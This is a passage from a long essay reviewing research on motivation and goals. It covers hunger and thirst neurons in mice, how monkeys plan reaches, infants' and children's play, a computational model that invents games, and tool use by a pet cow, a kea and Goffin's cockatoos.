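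Dickinson and Balleine had already distinguished two processes in 1994. In the first, a cue that predicts something relevant to the animal's present need affects its behaviour immediately, even if the animal has never experienced the outcome in that state. This process is called Pavlovian, after Ivan Pavlov, whose dogs learned to salivate at signals of food. In the second, the animal chooses an action for its result, relying on the value it has learned to give that result. The salt lever was a Pavlovian cue, and pressing it gained the rats nothing. In the sugar experiment, the lever and the chain were in the same box, so the sights and smells of the box couldn't favour one over the other. The rats had to rely on what they had learned, while hungry, about the pellets and the solution.

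The two processes are hard to separate completely. A rat that presses a lever for salt also sees the lever just before tasting salt, and in some experiments rats short of salt pressed such a lever more without first tasting salt again. But drugs can partly separate the processes. Wassum, Ostlund and colleagues (2011), in *Differential dependence of Pavlovian incentive motivation and instrumental incentive learning processes*, gave rats a drug that blocks receptors for dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain. The drug stopped cues from making the rats work harder or approach the place where food arrived, but the rats could still learn what a food was worth in a new state of hunger.

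*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not affect salt appetite, although it did affect how much water the animals drank. Dopamine may therefore not drive every desire for salt. Drinking salt solution and approaching a cue for it may depend on different parts of the brain.

For the salt rats, the lever became an invitation as soon as they needed salt. A goal in the fuller sense took longer to change, because the animal had to experience the outcome first. So the distinction between invitations and goals corresponds to a difference in how rats behave. Neither account explains why the brain keeps the two processes separate. A rat that remembers that the lever signals salt, and now finds salt attractive, would seem to have all the information it needs to choose an action that produces salt.

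### Hunger neurons

In mice, much of the urge to eat depends on a small group of cells in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain. These cells are called AgRP neurons, after a protein they make. When a mouse goes without food, the hormone ghrelin rises and the hormone leptin falls, and both changes make these cells more active.

Using a technique called optogenetics, researchers can add a gene to AgRP neurons that makes them respond to light, then shine light on them through a thin fibre in the brain. Switching these neurons on makes a well-fed mouse eat voraciously within minutes, and silencing them makes a hungry mouse stop eating. *NPY mediates the rapid feeding and glucose metabolism regulatory functions of AgRP neurons* notes that adult mice starve if researchers destroy these neurons.

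The light can also bring back a goal. According to *Ghrelin signalling in AgRP neurons links metabolic state to the sensory regulation of AgRP neural activity*, the light made well-fed mice perform a series of actions that had earned them food only when they were fasting. These mice had already eaten the food while hungry, so the result fits with incentive learning.

In 2015 Zachary Knight's laboratory recorded from these cells in awake mice and found that they went quiet within seconds of the mouse detecting food, before it had eaten any. Biologists had thought that lack of food switched the cells on, and that they switched off after the animal ate and its hormones gradually returned to normal. The review *Sense of Smell as the Central Driver of Pavlovian Appetite Behavior in Mammals* says that the response depends on how appetising and rich in energy the food is. Hormones still affect the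 cells, so the review goes too far when it concludes that they don't sense the body's nutritional state. They seem to respond both to how much energy the body has and to how much is about to arrive.

A mouse may see food but fail to get it, or the food may contain little energy. AgRP neurons stay quiet after a meal only if the gut signals to the brain that enough food has arrived. The sight and smell of food therefore seem to act as a forecast, which signals from the gut then confirm or correct. Detecting food also prepares the rest of the body. The same study links it to changes in heat production and to the liver getting ready for a meal.

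But if the hunger neurons go quiet when food appears, it is not obvious why the mouse eats it. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* describes an experiment that used light to activate these neurons for a while before the mice had any food. The light was then turned off and food was offered, and the mice ate for tens of minutes. The neurons' activity therefore has an effect that continues after the activity stops, apparently by making food more rewarding.

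That title calls the signal "positive", but Nicholas Betley, Scott Sternson and colleagues reported in 2015 that mice learn to avoid flavours and places they experience while their AgRP neurons are active, as if the activity were unpleasant. The results may be compatible, because hunger can be unpleasant when there is no food and also make food taste better. But they leave it unclear whether a mouse eats mainly to end a bad state or to get something good.

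### Thirst throughout the brain

The unpleasant side is clearer for thirst. Neuroscience News' *Uncovering the Neurons That Drive Thirst* quotes the abstract of a 2017 study in which William Allen and colleagues used light to switch on thirst neurons in the hypothalamus of mice. The mice drank and pressed a lever for water, and pressed faster when the light flashed more often. They also pressed a lever that only paused the stimulation. Since they got no water for this, it is good evidence that they disliked the stimulation.

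Thirst has to affect what the animal notices and does, which involves far more of the brain than these few cells. Allen, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Thirst regulates motivated behavior through modulation of brainwide neural population dynamics*, recorded 23,881 neurons in 34 brain regions of 21 mice. In each trial, a mouse with its head held in place smelled one of two odours. After one odour, licking a spout produced water, and after the other it produced nothing. On average, a mouse had drunk enough and stopped responding after 226 trials. Allen and colleagues then ran several dozen more trials to compare the brain's responses to the same odour with and without thirst.

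In thirsty mice, the water odour set off activity in the smell regions after about 150 milliseconds. The activity reached every recorded region within about 300 milliseconds, well before the first lick at 860 milliseconds on average. Once the mice had drunk enough, the same odour caused only a brief response. Allen and colleagues could still identify the odour from neural activity in the smell regions, but in much of the rest of the brain their accuracy was little better than chance. They had fitted their method to thirsty trials only, so some information may have remained in a form that it missed. It seems the mice could still smell the cue, but it no longer led to action.

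About 35% of the neurons also fired at different rates before any odour arrived, depending on whether the mouse was thirsty. So thirst affects the brain's state when the cue arrives, and that state changes the cue's effect. This is a plausible mechanism for Lewin's claim about hunger and bread, though the evidence concerns thirst in mice.

The mice were always thirsty early in a session and full later, so the change might have been due to tiredness or boredom. Allen and colleagues tested this in seven mice by switching on thirst neurons after the mice had stopped responding. The mice licked for water again until the stimulation ended. Of the neurons that had become less active when the mice were full, 67% became more active again. But activity in some regions, including the medial prefrontal cortex, still indicated that the mouse had drunk enough.

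Because the mice had done this task many times, the experiment can't show whether they licked to get water or out of habit. To find out, someone would have to combine the recordings with Dickinson's test.

Searching for water is also a distinct activity in simpler animals. In *A Single NPFR Neuropeptide F Receptor Neuron That Regulates Thirst Behaviors*, Orozco Ramirez, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that thirsty male fruit flies need the receptor for neuropeptide F, a signalling molecule, to search for water, and identified a role for a single neuron. Neuropeptide F resembles a molecule that AgRP neurons release in mammals. This similarity makes flies useful for working out a complete circuit, but it doesn't show that thirst works the same way in flies and mice.

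### Acting before the body runs short

In *homeostasis*, the body corrects deviations from a set point. But food takes time to digest, and water takes minutes to get from the gut into the blood. If a thirsty mouse kept drinking until its blood was back to normal, it would drink far too much. Its thirst neurons become less active while it drinks, and the AgRP neurons of a hungry mouse respond even earlier, when it detects food.

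*Allostasis* means regulating the body by predicting its needs and acting before a deviation occurs. Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer introduced the word in 1988. For example, a hiker drinks before a long climb, and the liver prepares for a meal before it is eaten. The AgRP results show why regulation needs external signals as well as internal ones, because the blood can't carry information about food the animal hasn't eaten yet.

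Some physiologists think the new word is unnecessary, since an animal can use predictions to keep a variable near a set point. The evidence about hunger and thirst neurons shows that the brain anticipates changes in the body. This rules out a simple thermostat but is compatible with both descriptions, so it doesn't settle whether the new word is needed.

Incentive learning also shows how limited this anticipation can be. A rat can respond to a signal that it will soon have food or water, and still not work out that a drink it has had only while hungry would be worth more when it is thirsty. Prediction works best when the animal or its ancestors have met the situation before. It can also work for a cue in a state the animal has never been in, as it did for the salt rats, but an animal that can predict one thing about its needs may not be able to predict others.

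### Two targets and one plan

Even after need and cues determine what an animal wants, it may have several ways to get it. In 2005 Paul Cisek and John Kalaska recorded from neurons in the dorsal premotor cortex, a region that helps prepare arm movements, while monkeys waited to learn which of two targets to reach for. Each of these neurons is most active before reaches in a particular direction. During the wait, neurons for both directions were active, as though the monkey were preparing two movements at once. When the monkey learned which target was correct, only the activity for that direction continued.

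In 2007 Cisek proposed a broader theory, the *affordance competition hypothesis*. He suggested that the brain starts preparing several available actions at once, and that these compete while information about needs and likely rewards favours some over others. On a traditional view, the brain decides what to do before it plans how to do it. Cisek uses "affordances" to mean the actions the brain is preparing. Gibson used the word much more broadly, to include actions the animal never notices.

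Experiments on people fit the idea, but the results have another possible explanation. When people have to start reaching before they know which of two targets is correct, they often start toward a point between the two. They may be averaging two plans, or they may have a single plan to aim for the middle because that is easy to correct later. The movement alone can't show which of these happened in the brain.

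The recordings from monkeys have a similar problem. Suppose a monkey guesses left on half the trials and right on the other half. An average over all the trials will show activity for both directions, even if the monkey never planned both at once. Researchers had to average because they recorded neurons one at a time, and a single neuron's activity varies too much to reveal the plan on any one trial.

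Cisek and Kalaska had checked for guessing, but in *Single reach plans in dorsal premotor cortex during a two-target task*, Dekleva, Kording and Miller (2018) found that the check could detect only a monkey that guessed left and right equally often, not one that strongly preferred one side. If a monkey nearly always starts by planning to reach right, the neurons for that direction are active whether the correct target turns out to be on the right or the left. Under the check, this wrongly counts as evidence that those neurons represent both targets. When Dekleva and colleagues ran the check on simulated data with a single but strongly biased plan on each trial, it indicated two plans (p < 10⁻¹⁰).

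This was a change of view for Dekleva and Miller. Two years earlier, in *Uncertainty leads to persistent effects on reach representations in dorsal premotor cortex* (Dekleva, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2016), they had written that dorsal premotor cortex appears to represent all the possible actions at once.

In the 2018 experiment, the researchers recorded between 108 and 154 neurons at once in each of two monkeys, enough to read the monkey's planned reach on a single trial. Two targets appeared on opposite sides of a screen and then vanished. After a short wait, one came back to show where the monkey should reach. The researchers compared activity during the wait with activity on trials with only one target, where they could identify the planned direction 97% of the time for one monkey and 98% for the other.

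On single trials, the activity almost always matched one plan or the other, although averaged over trials it again seemed to represent both targets. In simulations of a monkey holding two plans, 84% to 87% of the activity passed the researchers' threshold for a double plan. In the real monkeys, 6% and 3% did, compared with 3% and 1% when there was one target.

The monkeys' early plan also usually predicted which target they would choose when they were free to pick either. In over 90% of the cases where they reached for the wrong target, they had either stuck with their first plan or gone back to it after briefly planning the right one.

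This is strong evidence against two lasting plans in this task, but weaker evidence against competition in general. Dekleva and colleagues note that their monkeys didn't have to memorise anything and were under little time pressure, so they may have used a simpler strategy than monkeys in other studies. More training might also have led to double plans. The options may also have competed in another part of the brain, or one may have won before the period the researchers analysed, which began at least three-quarters of a second after the targets appeared.

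Later work suggests a compromise. In 2023 Nicolas Meirhaeghe, Alexa Riehle and Thomas Brochier reported that when monkeys prepared for two possible movements, their motor cortex was in a state between those suited to each movement alone. Dekleva and colleagues had earlier suggested that such a state might be one plan that is easy to switch either way, rather than two plans at once. A 2026 review by Pezzulo and colleagues, including Cisek, supports Cisek's broader idea. It still describes brains as organised largely around identifying possible actions, then planning and controlling them.

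In all these experiments, a correct reach to either target earned the monkey the same drink, so they show how an animal chooses a way to get a reward but not how it chooses between needs. Ethan Richman, William Allen and colleagues studied that second choice in 2023 by letting mice that were both hungry and thirsty choose between food and water at equal distances. The mice chose the same thing several times in a row, then switched at partly random times. Activity across the brain reflected which of the two a mouse was currently pursuing. An animal can therefore put off meeting a need that is still strong while it pursues another.

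### How much applies to people

People pass a version of Dickinson's test. The review *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* notes that people who have eaten their fill of one food lose interest in getting more of it, but usually still want other foods. It adds that this change shows up the first time they have a chance to act. The change may still depend on incentive learning, because someone who has just eaten too much of a food has also just tasted it on a full stomach. A more informative test would make people hungry or thirsty in a way they had never experienced with that food.

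Even then, people might not behave like rats, because they can be told things. A hiker who has never tasted a rehydration drink may look for one because a friend says it will help. Experiments on incentive learning in rats don't show whether the friend's advice changes the value she puts on the drink or only gives her a reason to try it.

Robinson and Berridge apply the salt experiment to addiction. They argue that if a bodily state can make a disgusting cue attractive, it could make a cue for a pleasant drug almost irresistible. The experiment shows that a craving needn't match any remembered pleasure. But it involved no drugs or addicted animals, so the claim about drug cues is still a hypothesis. The experiment would also be hard to repeat with people, since few have ever been seriously short of salt and depriving them of it would be dangerous.

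The brain evidence in people is less direct. *Human thirst behavior requires transformation of sensory inputs by intrinsic brain networks* used scans to argue that the small region that detects thirst in mice also does so in people, and then influences the intention to drink through several large networks. The hypothalamus is an evolutionarily old part of the brain, so a shared mechanism is likely. But the proposed order of events comes from a statistical analysis of brain activity. Allen and colleagues could switch the region on and off in mice, but the researchers couldn't do this in people to check the order.

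Researchers study hunger, thirst and lack of salt largely because these needs are easy to create and control. The experiments are therefore good for showing how a need affects a goal, but they can't show that every goal starts with a need.

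## Observation of play: goals that no bodily need explains

Play is a good place to look for goals that don't start with a need. *Goals as reward-producing programs* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues, 2025) mentions Gareth Wild, who set himself the goal of parking in every space of one supermarket car park. Lewin thought that every intention is built on a genuine need, so he would have had to find a need behind this goal. Children invent goals like this all the time, and researchers have looked for the beginnings of the ability in babies as young as three months.

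### A baby and a mobile

In *Meaning from movement and stillness*, Sloan, Jones and Kelso (2023) laid 16 babies aged three to four months under a mobile and tracked their feet with cameras. The mobile hung still for about two minutes. Then an experimenter made it turn, taking care not to match the baby's movements. The experimenter then tied one of the baby's feet to a sensor that controlled the mobile's motor, so that a bigger kick made the mobile turn faster. The foot stayed tied for up to six minutes. Then the experimenter untied it, and the mobile hung still again.

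The babies moved their feet 34% less when the experimenter turned the mobile than before, and often froze while it was moving. The tied foot travelled an average of 6.4 metres in the first minute after tying and 10.1 metres in each baby's most active minute. After the experimenter untied the foot, it still travelled 10.3 metres per minute. This last figure is more informative than the 10.1 metres, which is bound to be high because Sloan and colleagues selected each baby's most active minute.

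Psychologists have used this task for about half a century and have usually explained the kicking as reinforcement, meaning that the baby kicks more because the mobile's movement rewards kicking. *Infant Exploratory Learning* (Sargent, Schweighofer and colleagues, 2014) still describes it that way. Sloan and colleagues think reinforcement doesn't fully explain the kicking. The babies kicked less when the mobile first moved, and they kept kicking after it stopped responding, as if they expected it to move and were trying to get the connection back. On this account, a baby discovers that she is causing the movement, or in the researchers' words, that "I can make things happen".

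Sloan and colleagues also think the pauses help her discover this. During the tied phase, babies typically moved for about three seconds and then rested for about two. If a baby never stopped kicking, she couldn't tell whether something else was turning the mobile. One boy's activity nearly doubled about 95 seconds after the tied phase began, which the researchers interpret as a moment of discovery. Other babies sped up later and more gradually.

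The boy's sudden change is striking, but the most detailed analysis follows him alone, and some of the other babies showed the opposite pattern of variability around their own fastest change. Reinforcement also explains more than Sloan and colleagues allow. A reward strengthens whatever the baby was doing just before it, so kicking should not be expected to increase while somebody else controls the mobile. Animals that have learned to work for a reward also often work harder for a while after it stops. Dickinson's test for goals would help. An experimenter could let a baby watch the mobile until she was bored with it, then see whether she immediately kicked less with the mobile switched off.

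Reinforcement may explain all the kicking, but the mobile gives the baby no food, warmth or comfort. So something that meets no evident bodily need can still motivate a three-month-old to kick.

### Walking to nowhere in particular

A year later, many babies can walk. Hoch, O'Grady and Adolph (2018), in *It's the Journey, Not the Destination*, found that 15-month-olds in a room without toys walked as much as others in a room full of toys that encourage moving about, such as a stroller and a ball. Caregivers were there but didn't interact with the infants. The result calls into question what adults tend to assume, that babies walk to get to things.

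The toys did affect how infants walked. Infants with toys visited more of the room, spent less time within arm's reach of their caregiver, and took more steps at a time as the session went on. Infants without toys took fewer and fewer steps at a time and kept going over the same ground. Most walks in the toy room involved a toy. So toys gave infants somewhere to go and something to push, but infants didn't need them as a reason to walk.

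A conference abstract, *Increasing the cost of movement*, reports that about 60% of infants' walks don't end near a toy, a caregiver or anything to climb on. Infants often stop in the middle of the floor, or take a few steps on the spot.

It's hard to tell from this what the infants wanted. An infant may set off for a ball and lose interest halfway, or wander about and bump into one. *Changes in Posture and Interactive Behaviors as Infants Progress* followed infants from sitting to walking and found that they increasingly directed their behaviour at particular targets. This is compatible with the other findings, since infants can visit more targets every month and still take most of their walks without one. But a walk without a destination may also have no goal, unless the infant's goal is to walk. These studies are therefore good evidence that infants are active without needing anything,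 but weaker evidence that they invent goals.

In the study described in the conference abstract, 14-month-olds wore a snowsuit carrying 15% of their body weight to make walking harder. If infants weigh effort against results, they might save their energy for walks that lead somewhere. Instead, the share of walks that led somewhere fell in five of the first seven infants. Seven infants are far too few to settle the question, and the abstract calls the result preliminary.

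### Taking the long way round

By the age of four, children at play pursue outcomes and often make them harder to reach. In *Not Playing by the Rules*, Chu and Schulz (2023) tested whether they do this only when playing. In one task, a box of stickers stood at the centre of a spiral of dots on a carpet, and a child could walk straight to it or follow the spiral. In another, some pencils were in a cup within easy reach and others were stuck to a wall, some so high that the child had to jump. The experimenter either asked the child for help getting the stickers or a pencil, or suggested playing a game to get them.

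In two further tasks, the child had to search for a ball in either one drawer or a set of twelve, or for a musical button on a toy with either two buttons or eight. When the search had a practical purpose, such as finding a ball to roll down a ramp, it made sense to start with the smaller set. If the ball is as likely to be in the single drawer as among the twelve, a child who opens the single drawer first will open 4.25 drawers on average to find it, compared with 9.75 for a child who starts with the twelve.

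| Task | Harder way when asked to get the job done | Harder way when asked to play |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers, ages 4–5 | 0 of 19 | 12 of 19 |
| Pencils, ages 4–5 | 7 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Searching, ages 4–5 | 9 of 40 | 24 of 40 |
| Searching, ages 4–5, repeat experiment | 10 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Searching, age 3 | 17 of 29 | 22 of 29 |

The difference for the pencils alone wasn't statistically significant, perhaps because jumping for a pencil is tempting whatever the reason for fetching it. The difference for the three-year-olds wasn't significant either. Only 12 of those 29 children could say which search would be easier, so they may not have understood which choice was efficient. Most of the older children knew which search was easier, including most of those who chose the harder one.

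Chu and Schulz call the children who took the harder way *conditionally rational*, meaning that they took on needless effort but then acted efficiently within that choice. All 13 who went for a pencil on the wall reached straight up for it, and 11 of the 12 who took a detour to the stickers kept to the spiral. One child went round five times, and another walked it backwards. Children also seem to recognise play by its needless effort. When 24 children, mostly of preschool age, saw three stories in which a pair of characters did the same job, 14 picked the inefficient character as the one playing every time.

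The sticker task is the most convincing evidence here. The search tasks are weaker because the experimenter introduced the playful version as hide-and-seek, said she would hide the ball in a drawer, and asked which drawers the child wanted to play with. Children could reasonably conclude that the ball would be in whichever set they chose. With only one drawer there would be no need to search, so choosing twelve may have been the only way to have a game. Children also always did the playful search after the practical one.

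In all the tasks, an adult supplied both the target and the suggestion to play, and the spiral began at the door, a convenient place to start. Chu and Schulz accept that some children may have been responding to what the word "game" means, but doubt that this explains much, because the children made up their own constraints. Still, the experiments mainly show that children take on unnecessary effort to reach a goal somebody has given them. To see people invent the whole goal, researchers have to give them more freedom.

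### Ninety-eight games in a bedroom

Davidson and colleagues gave adults that freedom in a simulation of a child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and furniture. They asked each participant to explore the room and make up a game for one player, with a way of keeping score. They kept 98 games, excluding some that were unclear, broke the rules or were too complicated to analyse.

They then translated each game by hand into a small computer program that computes the score from a record of someone playing. Such a program is a reward function, except that the rule comes from a person's idea of a game rather than an engineer's plan for training a machine. Every program defines what counts as playing and how to score it, and may also define how to set up the room and when the game ends.

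In one simple game, the player puts a bin near the rug and throws balls into it. For a throw to count, the following have to happen in order:

1. The player is holding a ball.
2. The ball is moving and the player is no longer holding it.
3. The ball comes to rest in the bin.

Suppose each successful throw earns a point. A player throws a ball that bounces off the bed, and she earns nothing because the third condition isn't met. Her next throw lands in the bin and earns a point. Then she walks over to the bin and drops a ball in from directly above, which also earns a point because the rule doesn't restrict where she stands. Preventing this requires another condition. In one participant's game, the player throws a block from the rug onto the desk without leaving the rug or breaking anything on the desk. It would be much easier to walk over and put the block down, so this is another needless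 difficulty, this time one the participant invented.

The programs also show that people reuse some ideas much more than others. Davidson and colleagues counted 126 kinds of component in the games, such as "the player holds an object". The five most common made up almost half of all uses, but half of the kinds appeared only once. People chose goals that suited the objects' affordances. Many games involved throwing balls or stacking blocks, a few involved throwing blocks, and nobody proposed stacking balls.

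Davidson and colleagues then built a model that invents games. It gives each game *g* a score,

$f(g) = \theta \cdot \phi(g)$

where φ(*g*) is a list of 89 features, such as how long the program is and whether its parts refer to one another, and θ is the weight that each feature gets. To find the weights, they compared every human game with 1,024 damaged copies of it, in which they had replaced part of the program at random, and adjusted θ so that the real games scored higher. The model starts from random programs, changes and combines them, and keeps the highest-scoring game in each of 2,000 categories. The categories depend on things like how many kinds of throwing or stacking a game includes. The human games fell into only 47 of them.

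One hundred people each rated nine games without knowing where they came from. Davidson and colleagues found no significant difference between human games and the model's games from the same categories on any of seven questions, including how fun, creative and human-like they were. Raters found the model's games from categories with no human games harder to understand, less fun to play and less human-like. One such game combined throwing golf balls with placing blocks for no obvious reason.

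Davidson and colleagues overstate their result when they call the model's better games "indistinguishable" from human ones. The raters didn't agree very well, so the study could easily have missed a modest difference. GPT-4 had also rewritten all the games, including the human ones, in plain English, which may have removed some clues to their origin. Games with higher scores tended to get lower ratings for creativity, probably because more typical games score higher.

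The participants received $10, plus $2 if their game met the requirements. So this study is good evidence of what goals people can come up with, but provides little evidence of why they would do so without pay.

### Why bother?

Practice is the most obvious explanation for the infants. Toddlers take over 2,000 steps and fall about 17 times an hour during free play, and walking in an empty room improves their walking as much as walking to a toy does. But practice explains much less about why a four-year-old walks round a spiral five times, since she can already walk. Evolution may have made play enjoyable because it provides practice, but a child can enjoy walking without intending to get better at it.

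Curiosity has stronger experimental support, some of which Chu and Schulz review. Eleven-month-olds tend to bang an object that appeared to pass through a wall and drop one that appeared to float. They seem to be testing whatever surprised them. Curiosity could also explain the mobile, and possibly the choice of twelve drawers. It explains the stickers less well, because the box was in plain sight and a fifth lap would have taught the child very little.

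Children also learn how to play from other people. Hopscotch has many arbitrary rules that children don't invent for themselves, and most of the games in the simulated bedroom resemble games that adults already know. Social learning explains the form of a lot of play, but it can't easily explain a three-month-old's kicking.

Chu and Schulz suggest that people enjoy setting themselves problems, whether or not they learn anything from them. They think this could be useful in the long run, because someone who works on problems she doesn't have may come up with ideas she otherwise wouldn't. This explanation fits the spiral best, but it is close to the circular claim that children do it because they like doing it, so it needs predictions that the other explanations don't make. Chu and Schulz offer a few that they haven't tested, such as that children would rather tidy pencils into a box with a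 hole in the bottom than into an ordinary one. They also point out that few children would choose to walk twice as far to the school bus, so the pleasure may come from choosing the extra effort themselves. An experimenter could test this by letting some children invent a detour and telling others to take the same one. Watching children play won't separate these explanations, because a child may be practising, satisfying her curiosity and copying her brother at once.

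### Play and staying alive

If all goals come from self-maintenance, the child on the spiral is hard to explain. She would be no worse off if she walked straight to the stickers, and five laps use energy. An enactivist could say that play keeps children alive later by making them stronger and more skilful. That may well be true, but it explains play by how it helped past generations, which is the natural selection account. Habit doesn't explain much either, because the child who walked the spiral backwards had probably never done so before.

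*Enactivism and Ecological Psychology* describes an earlier mathematical model of the mobile task, in which the baby's sense of being an agent emerges from her spontaneous movement and the way it becomes linked to the mobile's. This fits the enactive idea that living things are active from the start. But the goal in this case comes from the link between the kicking and the mobile, and the explanation would work just as well if the baby's survival had nothing to do with it.

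The body's needs seem to affect how much children play. Five of the seven infants in weighted snowsuits spent less time moving, and many young animals play less when food is short. A need can therefore change the amount of play without determining what the play is about.

I think play is good evidence against the claim that every goal serves a need of the individual who has it.

Observations of play don't count against the weaker claim that only a self-maintaining being can have goals that matter to it, because everyone in these studies was alive. The game-inventing model has no needs and still produces goals that people find fun and sensible. But it never plays the games it invents, and it ranks one above another only because its weights come from people's games.

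## Observation and experiment: using objects for what they were not made for

A laundry bin is made to hold laundry, but someone who wants to throw balls at a target can use it as one. The bin always afforded this use, but nobody noticed until someone wanted a target. Roli and colleagues based their argument about screwdrivers and engine blocks on people's ability to find such uses. Some animals can also find new uses for objects.

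Knowing what a broom is for can keep a person from noticing what else it could do. Animals such as cows don't have this problem, because they don't know what a broom is for. Psychologists call the difficulty *functional fixedness* and have studied it since the 1930s, mostly with puzzles that people solve at a table.

### A cow with a deck brush

Veronika is a 13-year-old Swiss Brown cow kept as a family pet in the Austrian village of Nötsch. More than ten years ago her owner, the farmer and baker Witgar Wiegele, noticed that she picked up sticks in her mouth and scratched herself with them. In January 2026 two biologists from Vienna, Antonio Osuna-Mascaró and Alice Auersperg, reported their tests of her in *Current Biology*. Osuna-Mascaró laid a deck brush (a stiff broom for scrubbing floors) on the ground in front of her. He randomised whether the bristles pointed left or right, according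 to *Flexible use of a multi-purpose tool by a cow*, an account of the study by their university, Vetmeduni. Each time, he recorded which end she used and where she scratched.

NDTV's *Meet Veronika, First Cow In Human History Known To Use Tools* reports 76 uses of the brush over seven sessions of ten trials. In DW's *Meet Veronika, the clever cow with tools to scratch herself* (2026), Osuna-Mascaró says Veronika used the bristled end 2.5 times as often as the handle. If that ratio covers all 76 uses, she used the bristles about 54 times and the handle about 22 times. She scrubbed her back and other thick-skinned upper parts with long strokes of the bristles, and pushed the handle gently against the soft skin of her udder, belly and navel flap.

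The researchers first took her use of the handle for a mistake. But the brush's orientation was random, so if she had just grabbed the nearer end, she would have scratched her udder with the bristles about as often as with the handle. She also seems to have known where she itched before she picked up the brush. Live Science's *Ever watched a pet cow pick up a broom and scratch herself* reports that she would raise her tail in anticipation. Scientific American's *A tool-using cow is challenging what we know about farm animal intelligence* reports that she scratched only the rear half of her body, which she would otherwise struggle to reach.

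None of this shows how she came to match each end of the tool to a part of her body. Bristles presumably hurt on an udder, and she could have learned that by trial and error over ten years of practice. A more informative test would be to give her a tool with two unfamiliar ends, such as a sponge and a piece of rough bark, and see which one she tries first on her udder.

The closest comparison is with chimpanzees in the Congo Basin, which sometimes open a termite mound with one end of a stick and fish for termites with the other. Osuna-Mascaró acknowledges in *Researchers identify tool use in a pet cow* (Nicioli, 2026) that Veronika's task is spatially simpler. Scrubbing with bristles is also close to what they were made for, so using the handle is the better example of a new use.

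Veronika disproves the claim that cows can't use tools, but one cow can't show how common the ability is, as the farm animal researcher Christian Nawroth points out in Science Media Centre Spain's *It is demonstrated for the first time that a cow can use* (2026). Smithsonian magazine's *A Cow Named Veronika Can Scratch Her Back With a Broom* mentions anecdotes about goats and water buffalo using tools. Veronika's case also began with anecdotes, and it took 70 trials to turn it into evidence. Auersperg thinks Veronika owes her skill to a long life with plenty of things to pick up, not to an exceptional brain. That's plausible, since most cattle die young and have nothing to handle. Testing this explanation would require giving sticks to many cows and waiting to see whether they learn to use them.

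### A parrot with half a beak

A kea, a large parrot from New Zealand, preens by drawing its feathers between the upper and lower halves of its beak. Bruce, a kea in a wildlife reserve, is missing the upper half of his beak. He picks up a small pebble, wedges it in his lower beak, and draws his feathers between the pebble and his tongue.

Bastos, Horváth and colleagues (2021), in *Self-care tooling innovation in a disabled kea (Nestor notabilis)*, tested whether Bruce, the kea, was using pebbles on purpose. They set out what they would expect to see if he was, and watched him for 20 hours over nine days. They took this care because of a recent dispute about puffins. Other researchers had claimed, from two sightings, that puffins scratch themselves with sticks, but the only video showed a stick touching a puffin's chest for about a second. Critics replied that the bird might have been trying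 to scratch itself while it happened to be holding a stick.

He picked up a pebble and kept it for a while 32 times, and he preened with it 30 of those times. One of the exceptions was an aggressive display against another male. He dropped pebbles 262 times, and 250 of those times he fetched the pebble or found another before he went on preening. His pebbles had an average area of about 20 square millimetres in photographs, compared with 98 for stones that the researchers collected at random points in the aviary. He could hold much bigger things, such as a slice of carrot, so he probably chose small pebbles because they worked for preening. The researchers also watched the 12 other kea for 20 hours. Eight of those birds handled objects, 202 times in total, but none of them preened with one.

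This is much better evidence than the puffin video, because a coincidence wouldn't happen 30 times out of 32. It is less clear how much the pebble helps, and nobody compared the state of Bruce's feathers after preening with and without one. He preened without a pebble in 73 of 103 episodes, and the episodes with one lasted, if anything, a little longer. However, he preened his legs far more with a pebble than without.

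The other kea could perhaps also hold a pebble against the tongue. If so, the pebble affords preening to them too, but they have whole beaks and so no reason to use one. An accident changed Bruce's body but not his surroundings, which is roughly what an experimenter would want to do but can't. But Bruce may also differ from the others in ways unrelated to his beak.

### A ball and a stick

Goffin's cockatoos are small white parrots from the Tanimbar Islands of Indonesia. A few wild ones use tools, and captive ones do so readily. To test how far this goes, Osuna-Mascaró, Mundry and colleagues (2022), in *Innovative composite tool use by Goffin’s cockatoos (Cacatua goffiniana)*, built a puzzle box that works a little like crazy golf. The floor is a strip of carpet with a collapsible platform on each side, one of which holds a nut. The bird has to:

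1. Push a ball through a hole in the front of the box.
2. Insert a stick through the same hole or through one of the slits beside it.
3. Push the ball across the carpet onto the platform with the nut, which then collapses.

Three of 11 birds went on to solve the task nine times in a row, and two more solved it occasionally. The successful three each used the stick differently. Figaro gripped its end between beak and tongue, Pipin started with his foot, and Fini stood to one side and raked the ball towards her. An inherited routine would have looked more uniform. The birds also aimed the ball, which the researchers estimated went to the correct side first about two times in three, compared with one in two by guessing.

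Figaro needed over eight minutes to find the solution in his first trial. By the next session he could do it in 64 seconds, and eventually in about five seconds. Osuna-Mascaró and colleagues argue that such a sudden drop doesn't look like ordinary learning by association, which is usually gradual. But the drop came after the first success, so it shows that the birds learned quickly once they had a solution, but doesn't show how they found it.

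Two of the birds solved the task only occasionally. They always put the stick through the central hole, and if they hit the ball hard enough, it reached the platform. If it stopped short, they could have reached it only through a side slit, which they never tried. The researchers suggest functional fixedness, since earlier experiments had taught all these birds to put sticks through round holes, but they acknowledge that this is speculation. The explanation also stretches the term a little, because functional fixedness usually means fixation on what an object is for, and these birds were fixated on where to put the stick.

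After watching a successful bird, some birds brought the ball and stick together more often, and some attacked the box, but none of the previously unsuccessful birds learned to solve it.

### Three ways to use a hook

If practice can get a bird stuck in one way of using a tool, more varied practice might prevent it. Ibáñez de Aldecoa, Auersperg and colleagues (2022), in *Ratcheting up tool innovation in Goffin's cockatoos (Cacatua goffiniana)*, tested this with 13 cockatoos and a small steel hook. Seven birds learned to use the hook to pull a basket up, a little wagon towards them and a trap door down. The other six only pulled up the basket, but had as many trials in total. Both groups then faced new tasks.

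In the first, a bird had to hook a lever and lift it, which tipped a seesaw and slid the food out on the far side. Both groups needed about two sessions, with no clear difference between them. During the experiment, the researchers realised that this task was too much like the basket, which both groups knew, so they added another. In the new task, two hooks lay ready in a box, and only one would bring the food along when pulled. The birds with varied experience took 5.6 sessions on average to meet the standard, and the others took 9. All seven birds with varied experience met it, but only three of the other six did.

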